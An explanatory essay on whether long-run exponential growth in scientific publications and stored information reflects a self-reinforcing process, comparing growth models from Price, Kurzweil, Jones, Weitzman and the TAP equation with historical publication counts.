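# Does exponential growth in information output reflect an underlying dynamic?

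## What is growing, and what the growth is said to show

Many measures of the world's information output have grown by a roughly constant percentage a year for decades, and a few for centuries. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) fits a single growth curve to the records of four literature databases and estimates that the stock of scientific publications grew by 4.10% a year between 1670 and 2018. In *The World’s Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, Hilbert and López (2011) estimated that stored information worldwide grew by 23% a year between 1986 and 2007. Contaldi (2026) found that submissions to arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, grew by 9.0% a year from 2010 to 2022. Some writers see such regular growth as evidence of a self-reinforcing process that will also drive technological progress. Others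 attribute it to more researchers, cheaper equipment or changes in how output is counted.

Growth by a constant percentage per unit of time is exponential growth. A field that has 100 papers and grows by 10% a year has 110 papers a year later and 121 the year after that, so the second year adds eleven papers where the first added ten. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, an exponentially growing quantity traces a straight line. The time it takes to double depends only on the growth rate:

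doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Here g is the growth rate as a fraction (0.041 for 4.1%) and ln is the natural logarithm. At 4.10% a year, publications double every 17.3 years. The doubling time is 8.0 years at the arXiv rate and 3.3 years at the rate for stored information. Over long periods, modest differences in the rate produce large differences in the total. In fifty years, a quantity grows by a factor of about 7.5 at 4.1% a year and about 74 at 9%.

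The growth rates for papers and for arXiv are not directly comparable. Bornmann and colleagues analysed a stock, the cumulative number of publications, whereas the arXiv figure describes a flow, the number of new submissions each month. If a flow grows at a constant percentage rate for long enough, the stock it adds to ends up growing at the same rate, but in the short run the two growth rates can differ greatly. For example, if a stock of 1,000 papers normally gains 41 in a year and a war halves that year's output, the stock still grows by about 2%.

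### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Two other curves resemble an exponential for part of their course. A logistic curve is S-shaped, starting almost exponentially and levelling off at a ceiling. In the standard version, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the room left below the ceiling. A quantity at 1% of its ceiling therefore still grows at 99% of its initial percentage rate, and early data give almost no sign of a ceiling. Derek de Solla Price, the historian who pioneered the measurement of scientific growth, considered this shape for science. Bornmann and colleagues find it plausible in principle because the supply of researchers and capital is finite, but an exponential fitted their data for all publications better than a logistic curve.

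In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the quantity, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, which an exponential never does. The standard example is world population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic formula to 24 population estimates spanning about 2,000 years, and the formula reached infinity on 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the formula was more accurate during the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and actual growth began to fall behind it only around 1993. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* reports the view of the economist Javier Birchenall, who accepts the mathematics but thinks the mistake was to treat a passing demographic change as a universal law.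 The growth rate of world population peaked in the early 1960s, as the mathematician and biologist Joel Cohen points out in *'Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026'*, a Slovenian news report, so the formula stopped describing population growth almost as soon as von Foerster published it, even though it had fitted closely over several centuries.

### Data, information and knowledge

The word "information" covers several things that need not grow together. Data are symbols, which digital devices store and send as binary digits (0s and 1s). Information, in the technical sense that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, is whatever reduces a receiver's uncertainty, and one bit of it halves that uncertainty. A symbol that the receiver could have predicted adds data without adding information. A common computer code uses eight binary digits for each letter of English, but Shannon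 estimated that English text carries only about one bit per letter, because the preceding letters make the next one partly predictable. Compression software removes this redundancy.

The choice between the two units can change a growth rate considerably. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, illustrate this with a device that holds 1 MB of video. They assume that nobody compressed video in 1986 and that compression improved in steps until 2007. The device's capacity in binary digits stays at 1 MB throughout. The amount of information it can hold, measured against the best compression of 2007, rises from 0.0167 MB in 1986 to 0.33 in 1993, 0.45 in 2000 and 1 in 2007. That is a sixtyfold increase, or about 22% a year. Video is an extreme case because it compresses so well. Internet connections carry a mixture of content,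 and Hilbert and López estimate that better compression tripled the information that a given bandwidth carried between 1986 and 2007.

Neither unit measures knowledge. Hilbert and López state that bits do not capture the value of a message, and they count a second copy of a film the same as the first. By their conversion, one minute of television contains as much information as 7.75 million to 19 million written words, most of it visual detail that a viewer may never notice. Deciding what counts as knowledge requires judgement. The sociologist Robert Merton described a scientific contribution as an offering "accepted, however provisionally, into the common fund of knowledge". There is no record of such acceptance across all of science, so researchers usually use the number of papers as a proxy. That number tracks knowledge well only if the average paper contributes about as much in one decade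 as in another.

### The "information explosion" and its supposed cause

Concern about the growth of information began before most people had heard of a computer. *OED Revisits “Information”* (Press, 2011) reports that the *Oxford English Dictionary* now dates the phrase "information explosion" to 1941, in a quotation that credits the explosion with making people better informed than they used to be. Pat Weaver, the president of the American broadcaster NBC, used the phrase in a 1955 speech about television. He was also optimistic and expected people to learn to handle the growth and benefit from it.

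In 1944 Fremont Rider, a librarian at Wesleyan University, calculated that American libraries would have to double their capacity every 16 years to hold all the scholarly and popular works of value, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief history of big data everyone should read* (2015). He also speculated about the size of Yale's library in 2040. At his rate, the collection would double six times in those 96 years, making it 64 times as large.

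Rider's arithmetic required no theory of why the number of books grew, but Price offered one, holding that science follows a law of exponential growth in which "the bigger a thing is, the faster it grows". The systems theorist Francis Heylighen more explicitly inferred an underlying mechanism from regular growth in *The Socio-technological Singularity*, a Principia Cybernetica Web page he wrote in 1997 and revised in 2002. He observes that large-scale quantities such as wealth, life expectancy and the speed of information processing increase with surprising regularity, most of them with a constant doubling period. He argues that this means the underlying growth mechanism is stable and produces "a fixed number of new items for a given number of existing ones".

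By Heylighen's figures, scientific discovery doubles about every 15 years. He thinks the doubling time is shrinking as people communicate and process new results more efficiently, which would make the growth faster than exponential and possibly hyperbolic. He also holds that non-material variables such as information and innovation are not limited by finite resources, and he expects a fundamental transition in the first half of the twenty-first century. He warns against taking models of such a transition literally, because using a different variable or range of data can change the date at which they reach infinity or remove it altogether. He does not give a similar warning about inferring a stable mechanism from a constant doubling time.

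In any exponentially growing stock, the number of new items per existing item is constant, because that ratio is the growth rate. A constant ratio therefore does not show that the existing items produce the new ones. Suppose a charity prints pamphlets with a grant that its donor raises by 4% every year. The print run grows by 4% a year, and in time the stock of pamphlets does too, with a fixed number of new pamphlets for each old one. If a fire destroyed the warehouse, next year's print run would still be as large as planned. Losing every past scientific paper would surely damage next year's science, but a growth curve cannot show by how much.

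There is also some doubt that the growth is a single exponential. Bornmann and colleagues found that a curve with several segments, each with its own growth rate, fits the publication record far better, so the 17.3-year doubling time is an average over periods of faster and slower growth.

### Three readings of the same curve

Growth in a quantity is self-driven when the quantity's own level causes it. Papers contain methods and results that make further papers possible, and if every thousand papers make about forty new ones possible each year, the stock grows by about 4% a year. Scientists obviously build on earlier work, but growth is self-driven in this sense only if doubling the stock of results doubles the yearly output of the same number of scientists with the same equipment.

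Input-driven growth has a real cause outside the series. If the number of researchers rises by 4% a year and each of them writes at a steady pace, the yearly output of papers rises by 4% whether or not accumulated knowledge makes anyone more productive. Bornmann and colleagues link changes in science's growth rate to economic and political events such as industrialisation and the Second World War. The timing gives this reading some support, since people and money moved in those periods, but it is not decisive, because a war could just as easily interrupt self-reinforcing growth.

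A measurement artefact is apparent growth that comes from a change in what people count or how they count it. For example, a database that starts to index conference proceedings gains records even if nobody has done any more research. One such change produces a step in the curve, and only a long run of them could look like exponential growth. The video example shows a subtler case, in which someone who estimates how much hardware the world owns from a series measured in compressed bits mistakes better software for more equipment.

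One series can combine all of these, and the total doesn't show how much each contributes. Hilbert and López give a hypothetical case in which the capacity to store information grows 36-fold from one year to the next. The number of devices doubles, the hardware capacity of each device triples, and better compression adds a factor of six (2 × 3 × 6 = 36). The increase in devices reflects spending. The hardware factor might be partly self-driven, if engineers use existing computers to design better ones. The compression factor would not appear in a count of binary digits.

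The arXiv record is a real example of such a mixture. Contaldi attributes its faster growth after 2022 to a boom in research on artificial intelligence (AI). He traces a further rise since late 2025, mainly in other fields, to AI tools that can do much of the work of producing a paper. He infers this from the timing and the pattern across fields, and does not identify which papers involved such tools. (An AI model carried out the analysis for his paper and wrote the first draft under his direction.) Easier production is an input like any other when papers are simply being counted, but part of the rise may be an artefact if papers are used as a proxy for knowledge. Contaldi concludes that publication counts in the affected fields are no longer comparable with those from before the change. He adds that one cannot tell from submissions alone whether the number of established results has risen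 as well.

### Why the cause matters to a forecaster

The readings lead to different predictions when circumstances change. Suppose the number of researchers, their budgets and the price of their equipment all stay fixed from next year. A self-driven process would continue to grow at the same percentage rate, at least until it reached some limit of its own. An input-driven flow would level off, and the stock would then gain the same number of items every year. A stock of 1,000 papers that gains 41 a year takes 24 years to double instead of 17, and another 49 years to double again. If the growth is an artefact, it would continue for as long as the counting rules kept changing, but it would be no guide to the future of technology whether it continued or stopped.

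A forecaster who believes in the self-driven reading can therefore extend the curve without separate forecasts of funding or population, and should focus on looking for a ceiling. One who believes in the input-driven reading has to forecast the inputs, and the output curve adds little. But both readings predict the same exponential growth as long as the inputs keep growing at their usual rate, so decades of smooth growth are not evidence for one over the other, however good the fit. The useful evidence comes from periods when the growth of inputs changed, or from studies that measure the inputs directly.

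Whether an input lies outside the process also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. Bornmann and colleagues treat economic growth as an input to science because, they argue, modern science cannot function without money. They also acknowledge earlier work that ties scientific growth to economic development. If research raises incomes and higher incomes pay for more researchers, then the growth in papers is input-driven, but science and the economy together form a self-driven system. This loop lasts only while discoveries keep raising incomes, some of the extra income goes to research, and people or machines are available to do the additional work.

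## Models that produce exponential growth

Several different mechanisms produce exponential growth. Writing each one as an equation shows its assumptions and which observations would count against it. In the equations below, dN/dt is the change in a quantity N per unit of time, such as the number of papers scientists add in a year. Dividing dN/dt by N gives the percentage growth rate.

### Growth in proportion to the stock

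Price's rule that bigger things grow faster is the simplest case:

dN/dt = kN

Here N is the stock of papers and k, the growth rate, is a constant. The solution is N = N₀e^(kt), where N₀ is the starting stock and e is the base of the natural logarithms. (The constant k is the continuous version of an annual rate g, with k = ln(1 + g), so growth of 4.1% a year corresponds to a k of 4.02%.)

Price called the regular doubling of science a "fundamental law", as Pendlebury notes in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, although he knew that it could not last. According to *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, he liked to speak of laws where others would have spoken of hypotheses or empirical generalisations. He was impressed that the regularity seemed to persist through quite large social, political and economic changes (Price, 1965).

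The equation has no term for scientists, money or equipment, which makes it easy to test against interruptions. If a disaster destroyed a tenth of the world's usable results, yearly output would fall by a tenth, growth would continue at the old percentage rate, and the stock would stay 10% below its former path permanently. If a war stopped all research for five years, all later growth would be delayed by five years. A stock that caught up with its former path would contradict the equation, because something other than the stock must be driving the recovery.

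Taken literally, the equation also allows the literature to grow without any scientists. If the growing literature is assumed to produce new scientists, the explanation then depends on whatever determines the number of scientists.

### Kurzweil's loop between computers and knowledge

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil derives exponential growth from two quantities that drive each other. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, writes V for the speed of computation per unit of cost and W for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers:

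V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first line into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). This is Price's equation with computing added to the feedback loop. Kurzweil considers the first line conservative because independent innovations usually multiply one another's effects. A better type of circuit, a better processor design and a faster algorithm each multiply V by a separate factor.

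This version predicts a constant growth rate, which Kurzweil's own data contradict. By his account, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it and every year by 2005. He therefore adds the resources that society devotes to computing, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially, with N = c₃e^(c₄t). New knowledge now depends on both the speed and the quantity of computing:

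dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The percentage growth rate of W is c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself grows exponentially. Adding up that rate from time zero gives a double exponential:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

If the doubling time fell from three years to one in about a century, as Kurzweil's figures indicate, the growth rate tripled. In his equation, that rate is proportional to N, the resources devoted to computing, so those should have roughly tripled too. He puts them at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, and it is not credible that the world spent a third of that in the age of mechanical calculators. Either extra resources speed up progress much less than proportionally, or something else accounts for the acceleration.

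The philosopher Anders Sandberg raises a different objection in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a survey of mathematical models of runaway technological growth. He finds it unclear why N should grow independently at a steady rate when knowledge presumably contributes to that growth. If N is proportional to W, the equation becomes dW/dt = cW², and the solution W = W₀/(1 − cW₀t) reaches infinity at t = 1/(cW₀). Kurzweil's double exponential therefore depends on omitting a kind of feedback that he emphasises elsewhere.

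Kurzweil considers equations in which W reaches infinity in finite time, including dW/dt = W² and dW/dt = C^W, where C is a constant above 1. He rejects them because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because the trends match a double exponential. He proposes dW/dt = W + W ln W instead. He justifies the logarithm as a network effect, in which each user's benefit rises with the logarithm of the number of users, but he does not measure this effect. His printed solution, exp(e^t), is wrong because it solves the equation without its first term. Sandberg gives the correct solution, exp(e^t − 1), which is also a double exponential. Sandberg also shows that the result depends heavily on the form of the feedback, since squaring the logarithm makes W reach infinity in finite time again.

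The loop between V and W, the core of the model, is hard to test because Kurzweil does not measure W separately from the computers it is supposed to explain. An independent measure of W would allow a strict test of whether, at fixed resources, computers a hundred times as fast yield a hundred times as much new design knowledge each year, as the model predicts.

### Ideas, researchers and population

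Economists usually put people into the equation explicitly. In the semi-endogenous growth model, which the economist Charles Jones has developed since the 1990s, research produces growth, but the long-run rate of growth depends on population, which comes from outside the model. In a general form, the equation for new ideas is

dA/dt = δL^aA^b

where A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent a is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent b describes how existing ideas affect new research. A positive b means that past discoveries make researchers more productive, and a negative b means that past discoveries have used up the easier opportunities. Price's rule is the special case in which b is exactly 1 and L is constant.

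Jones (1998), in *Growth*, takes b to be below 1. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

g = δL^aA^(b−1)

For g to stay constant, the product on the right must stay constant too. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, then L^a grows at rate an. Because b is below 1, A^(b−1) shrinks as ideas accumulate, at rate (1 − b)g. The two changes cancel when an = (1 − b)g, which gives

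g = an/(1 − b)

Steady growth in ideas therefore requires steady growth in researchers. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, ideas grow at 4% a year if the number of researchers grows at 2% a year. If n is zero, the only steady growth rate is zero. Research still adds ideas each year in that case, but they are an ever smaller percentage of the stock.

Unlike in Price's model, ideas grow faster than usual after part of the stock is lost, because a smaller A makes A^(b−1) larger. Growth slows again as the stock nears its old path. A permanent rise in the share of people who do research also speeds up growth for a while and leaves the stock permanently above its old path, but the growth rate returns to an/(1 − b). The model would be refuted if the number of researchers and the quality of their equipment stayed constant for decades while the percentage growth of ideas did not decline.

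If b = 1, the growth rate is δL^a, so growth should accelerate as the research workforce grows. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this has not happened in industrialised economies, which suggests that b is below 1. Later estimates of falling research productivity support the same conclusion.

Other economists built models in which growth continues without a rising population. Research improves separate product lines, and a larger population creates proportionally more lines, so the number of researchers per line and the growth rate stay the same. Jones objects that this works only if b is 1 within each line and the number of lines keeps exact pace with population. Growth accelerates as before if lines multiply more slowly than people, and long-run growth again depends on population growth if they multiply faster.

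Jones's own model also contains an equation of the form dL/dt = nL, so the same complaint might apply to it. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) replies that populations have a physical reason to grow in proportion to their size, since cells divide and people have children, but ideas do not. This explains why a population can grow exponentially, but it will keep doing so only if the birth rate stays high enough, and world population growth has already peaked. Research can grow faster than the population for a time by employing a larger share of people, but that share cannot rise forever.

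The conclusion changes again if L depends on A, so that the research workforce grows along with its own output. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg reviews, better technology feeds more people and more people invent more technology, with population always at the limit set by the food supply. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size, which produces the hyperbolic curve that von Foerster fitted. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, obtained a similar result for machines that can do the work of computer scientists. In his model, money buys such machines, and a larger research community of people and machines makes computing cheaper more quickly. With a four-year doubling time at the start, and spending that initially adds 10% to the community each year, the equations reach infinity after about 11 years.

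### Fifty years with a fixed number of researchers

A numerical comparison shows how far Price's rule and the semi-endogenous equation can diverge. Suppose a field has 1,000 results and has been growing by 4.1% a year, and suppose that the number of researchers then stays fixed for fifty years. Under Price's rule, nothing changes. In the semi-endogenous equation, δL^a becomes a constant, and the solution is

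A = A₀[1 + (1 − b)kt]^(1/(1−b))

where k is again 4.02%. The table gives the stock after fifty years for several values of b. Its last column shows how fast the number of researchers would have to grow to keep the original rate going, with a = 1.

| Model | Stock after 50 years | Results added in 50 years | Growth rate in year 50 | Growth in researchers needed to keep 4.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
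| Price's rule (b = 1) | 7,460 | 6,460 | 4.1% | none |
| b = 0.8 | 5,410 | 4,410 | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| b = 0.5 | 4,020 | 3,020 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| b = 0 | 3,010 | 2,010 | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| b = −2 | 1,920 | 920 | 0.6% | 12.8% |

The values 0.8 and −2 correspond to Jones's estimates for computer chips and for the productivity of the whole US economy. The table illustrates a range and does not forecast the growth of the literature, because these values do not come from counts of papers. With b = 0, output depends only on input, and the stock grows in a straight line.

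The differences take time to appear. Ten years into the freeze, the stock with b = 0.8 is only about 1.5% smaller than under Price's rule. An observer would learn very little from a short pause in hiring, particularly if the database changed its coverage in the meantime.

### Recombining existing ideas

In the models so far, the exponent on existing knowledge is a number to estimate. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman tried to derive the effect of old ideas from how people make new ones. He compares research to an agricultural station that cross-pollinates existing plant varieties to obtain better ones. With A ideas there are A(A − 1)/2 possible pairs. A hundred ideas give 4,950 pairs and two hundred give 19,900, so doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

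If nothing limits it, this process grows faster than exponentially. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example that starts with 100 ideas, where 1% of the untried pairs produce a useful new idea in each round. The number of ideas rises to 149 and then to 210. Continuing the calculation gives 319, 607, 1,939 and 18,889. The first three increases are 49%, 41% and 52%, which could be mistaken for noisy exponential growth, but the next three are 90%, 219% and 874%.

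Weitzman nevertheless obtains steady growth in the long run, because somebody has to turn each promising combination into something usable. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate the argument in continuous time. Let H be the number of new combinations per year, Y the economy's output and s the share of output that goes to research. Each combination then receives sY/H of research money. As combinations multiply, this amount becomes very small, and the chance of success is approximately p times the money spent, where p is a constant. The yearly number of useful ideas is

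dA/dt = H × p × (sY/H) = psY

In Weitzman's model, the number of combinations cancels out, and only the research budget matters. In the long run, output grows in step with knowledge and capital, so ideas grow exponentially even with a constant labour force, which contradicts the semi-endogenous model. The cost of a useful idea should settle at 1/p, so a continuing rise in that cost, after inflation, would be evidence against Weitzman's model.

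When Tsur and Zemel let society choose how much to spend on research in this model, they find that growth continues only if the long-run return on capital exceeds the rate at which people discount the future. The economy must also start with enough capital. Otherwise it may do no research and stagnate, even though it has many untried combinations.

Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, keeps the combinations but changes the limit on them. He treats the quality of each combination as a random draw from a distribution in which very good results are extremely rare. In a simple distribution of this kind, the best of K draws improves only with the logarithm of K. But M ingredients can form 2^M combinations, and the logarithm of 2^M is M ln 2, so the best combination improves in proportion to the number of ingredients. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does the quality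 of the best combination. The growth in ingredients still needs an explanation. The model also predicts that the number of good new ideas should itself grow exponentially, which Jones highlights as a difference from related models.

The TAP equation goes further and includes combinations of any number of items. Its name comes from the Theory of the Adjacent Possible, the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea that what already exists limits what can appear next. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, write it as

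M(t+1) = M(t)(1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ × (number of ways to choose i items from M(t))

M is the number of items, μ is the fraction that disappears in each step, and αᵢ is the fraction of combinations of i items that succeeds. The sum runs from i = 2 to M. If αᵢ has the same value α for every i, the sum equals α(2^M − M − 1). With α = 1 and no losses, 2 items become 3, then 7, then 127, and then more than 10^38.

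With a low success rate, the same equation produces a long plateau and then a sudden rise. When Cortês and colleagues start with two items and a success rate of one in ten thousand, M barely grows for thousands of steps, then explodes at about step 7,800. The rise is sudden because each new item at least doubles the number of possible combinations, so the second addition takes at most half as long as the first, the third at most a quarter as long, and so on. All the additions together take at most twice as long as the first, however many there are.

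In the model, making larger combinations harder delays the explosion but does not stop it. Losses can stop it only above a critical rate, which is 0.5% per step in one example. Losses of 0.4999% in that example postpone the explosion from step 85 to step 686. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives a continuous version that reaches infinity at a date proportional to 2^(−M₀), where M₀ is the initial number of items, so each extra initial item halves the wait. For large M, this version has the same form as Kurzweil's discarded equation dW/dt = C^W, with C equal to 2.

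The basic TAP equation produces a plateau, so it does not describe the scientific literature, which has grown for three centuries. Cortês and colleagues also study a variant in which single items often give rise to modified versions of themselves, while combinations are rare. If modification adds 1% per step and combinations succeed one time in a million, M grows almost perfectly exponentially for about 210 steps, until it reaches about 17, and then explodes. Almost nothing in the exponential phase indicates that an explosion is coming. This is a weakness in the model, because continued exponential growth can never refute it: anyone who expects an explosion can always assume a smaller α. Evidence would have to come from measuring how often combinations succeed.

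### A succession of S-curves

In all these models, a single process runs throughout. Exponential growth can also be the combined result of many processes that each come to an end. A single technology often follows a logistic curve:

dn/dt = rn(1 − n/K)

For the spread of a product, n is the number of users, K is the number of possible users, and r is the rate at which one user persuades others when hardly anyone has the product. The term in brackets is the fraction of possible users who do not yet have it.

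Suppose that a new technology arrives every ten years and that each has a ceiling 30 times as high as the last. Performance then rises by about 40% a year on average and doubles roughly every two years, even though each technology levels off. The long-run trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale because the spacing and the ratio are constant. If each ceiling exceeded the last by a fixed amount instead of a fixed factor, the trend would be linear. The model does not explain why new technologies should arrive at regular intervals.

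Computing is a practical example of such a sequence. Moore's law is the observation by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, later about every two years. Engineers achieved this by shrinking each component to about 71% of its former length and width, which halves its area. Because each step shrinks components by the same proportion, repeating it at regular intervals produces exponential growth. For about thirty years, a method that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM proposed in 1974 kept the heat per unit of area constant as components shrank. When the method stopped working, clock speeds levelled off at around 3.5 GHz, and manufacturers began to put several processors on one chip.

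More processors make a computer faster only if the rest of the system can use them. According to a formula by the computer designer Gene Amdahl, a hundred processors speed up a program by a factor of about nine if a tenth of it has to run in sequence. John Gustafson, a computer scientist, pointed out that users often give a larger machine a larger problem. If the sequential part takes a tenth of the time on the larger machine, a hundred processors do about 90 times as much work as one. Further improvement of whole systems thus depended on finding tasks with large amounts of data to process in parallel.

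Chipmakers also need each generation of chips to earn more than the last, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years. Sales finance better chips, which attract more buyers and make new uses possible. This loop is self-driven, but it depends on household and business spending and needs exponential growth at the level of the chip, the system and the market at once. If growth at any level stalls for long without a replacement, overall growth should slow. The account would also be wrong if individual technologies showed no sign of levelling off before others took over, but clock speed did level off.

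Replacements need not arrive at a constant pace. Sandberg reports an analysis by François Meyer and Jacques Vallée in which logistic curves for individual technologies combine into trends that rise faster than exponentially. He also describes a model of cities in which each innovation averts a shortage of resources, but the next shortage arrives sooner because the city is larger. The economist Robin Hanson, by contrast, found that a few successive exponentials fitted world economic output over two million years better than a hyperbolic curve did. Their doubling times were 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. Growth that seems to accelerate over the whole period can therefore consist of a few long periods, each with its own constant growth rate.

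### What a straight line on a logarithmic plot can distinguish

Many of these cases fit into one equation that Sandberg uses to compare growth models:

dX/dt = gX^φ

Growth is exponential only if φ is exactly 1. If φ is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as X rises, and the line on a logarithmic plot bends downwards. If φ is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and the line bends upwards.

Real data rarely show whether φ is exactly 1 or only close to it. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 2% a year. After 50 years it has reached 2.59 if φ is 0.9, 2.72 if φ is 1 and 2.87 if φ is 1.1. A modest change in what a database includes could hide differences of that size. After 200 years the values are 29, 55 and 165, so a long and consistent record can distinguish the three cases much better, provided that nothing else changes the growth rate during that time.

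A perfectly straight line on a logarithmic scale is consistent with Price's rule, the semi-endogenous equation with a steadily growing number of researchers, Weitzman's economy in the long run, and the TAP variant before its explosion. A regular series of S-curves produces a nearly straight line. Such a line can rule out a single logistic curve already near its ceiling, the flat plateau of the basic TAP equation, or a hyperbolic curve close to its final date.

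Once the line bends upwards, the difference between double exponential and hyperbolic growth matters. Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date, while a double exponential stays finite at every date, however fast it rises. The table compares the two with ordinary exponential growth. All three start at 1 and initially grow at a continuous rate of 2% a year. In the two accelerating cases, that rate doubles in the first fifty years.

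| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic (φ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 75 | 4.5 | 14 | 16 |
| 90 | 6.0 | 36 | 100 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 76 | infinite |

The accelerating curves are nearly identical for the first fifty years, with the double exponential slightly ahead. An analyst with only fifty years of data could not tell from the fit whether the formula stops giving values after a certain date.

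The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, whose argument Sandberg discusses, avoid the problem by ruling out such formulas in advance. They require that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and never have been zero at a finite date in the past. Only φ = 1 meets both conditions. Sandberg replies that an abstract model need not hold for all time. On this view, an equation with φ above 1 must stop working by the date when it predicts infinite knowledge, but it may describe growth well for decades before something it leaves out, such as a shortage of resources, becomes important and makes it fail earlier.

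## Counts of scientific publications since the seventeenth century

The scientific literature is the longest record for testing these models, because the first scientific journals date from 1665. Price (1951), in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, began with two shorter series. He first counted the papers listed since January 1900 in *Physics Abstracts*, a journal of summaries. The cumulative total grew almost perfectly exponentially between 1920 and 1937. He also traced a small branch of mathematics, the theory of determinants and matrices, through a history of the subject and two reviewing journals. The number of papers in this field doubled every 11.8 years from about 1760 to 1880, after which the field gained roughly the same number each year. Price thought that a doubling time of ten or eleven years was typical of science in its exponential periods.

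Price later applied the method to journals. In *The Chicago lectures; Derek J. de Solla Price, part 2*, he put their growth at 5% a year since the seventeenth century, doubling about every 15 years. Two of every three journals ever founded had closed by the time of the lectures, leaving about 35,000. According to Lehigh University's *Number of Journals*, his well-known graph counts foundings and ignores closures. It therefore cannot fall, even when more journals close than open.

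Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, gave a doubling time of 10 to 15 years for both the literature and the scientific workforce. He estimated that science had grown by a factor of a little under a million in nearly three centuries, which is about 20 doublings, or one every 15 years. The first page of *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond* has his often-quoted remark that 80 to 90% of all scientists who ever lived are alive now. This follows from the same growth rate. If the number of new scientists doubles every 15 years and each lives for 45 years after starting work, seven-eighths of them are alive at any time, so the remark would have been as true in 1800 as in 1960.

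The doubling time also depends on how good a paper must be to be counted. The New York Review of Books, in a review of Price's work, gave a doubling time of 10 to 15 years for science as a whole but 20 years for very good work. If the doubling times are 15 and 20 years, the total number of papers grows 16-fold in 60 years while the number of very good papers grows 8-fold, so the share of very good papers halves.

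### Price's two explanations

In 1951 Price supposed that yearly output is proportional to the number of people doing research, and rough calculations supported this for recent years. On this input-driven explanation, a field grows exponentially while it attracts researchers at an increasing rate, and linearly once their number stops rising. If the number of mathematicians working on determinants was constant after 1880, their growing stock of theorems did not make them publish any faster. However, Price inferred the constant workforce from the constant output and did not count the mathematicians.

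By 1965 his explanation was self-driven. Price held that old science breeds new, and he derived a growth rate from citations. The average paper receives one new citation a year, and a new paper contains about twelve references. Every reference in a new paper is a citation of an older one, so

new papers per year × 12 = stock of papers × 1

New papers therefore amount to one-twelfth of the stock each year, or about 8%.

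The arithmetic is right, but it holds whatever causes the growth. If government funding alone made the literature grow by 8% a year, and authors listed twelve references out of custom, the average paper would still receive one citation a year. The number of references is not fixed, either. In *The Memory of Science* (2016), Pan, Petersen and colleagues analysed 32.6 million publications from 1965 to 2012 and found that the number of references per publication grew by 1.8% a year.

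### Two modern reconstructions

No database contains every scientific publication since the seventeenth century. Marx and Bornmann (2016) explain in *Change of perspective* that most databases go back no further than about 1900. One alternative is to count the references in recent papers by the year of the work they cite, since a reference list can include a work of any age. This method misses any work that nobody cites.

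Bornmann and Mutz (2015) analyzed 755.6 million references in papers published between 1980 and 2012. They used segmented regression, which fits several exponentials end to end and estimates the dates, called structural breaks, at which one gives way to the next. They found three phases of growth, followed by a steep fall after 2000, which occurs because the newest papers have had little time to collect citations.

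The later study by Bornmann and colleagues counted publications directly in four databases. Dimensions goes back to 1665, Microsoft Academic to 1800, Scopus to 1861 and Web of Science to 1900. The researchers statistically estimated the missing early years of the shorter series, so only Dimensions provides evidence for the period before 1800. The table gives the periods between the estimated breaks in both studies.

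| What the study counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works cited in papers of 1980–2012, by year of the cited work | 1650–1753 | 0.45% | 156 |
| | 1753–1926 | 2.35% | 30 |
| | 1926–2000 | 8.13% | 8.9 |
| Cumulative publications in four databases | 1670–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 |
| | 1809–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 |
| | 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 |
| | 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 |
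| | Whole period, single exponential | 4.10% | 17.3 |

The two studies disagree most clearly about the twentieth century, probably largely because papers are cited less as they age. Counting cited references therefore understates earlier output and overstates growth. If output grows by 5% a year and each additional year of age reduces the citations per paper by 3%, the count of cited works grows by about 8.2% a year (1.05/0.97 = 1.082). Bornmann and Mutz considered their high rate an overestimate for this reason. When they counted Web of Science publications directly for 1980 to 2012, they found growth of only 2.96% a year.

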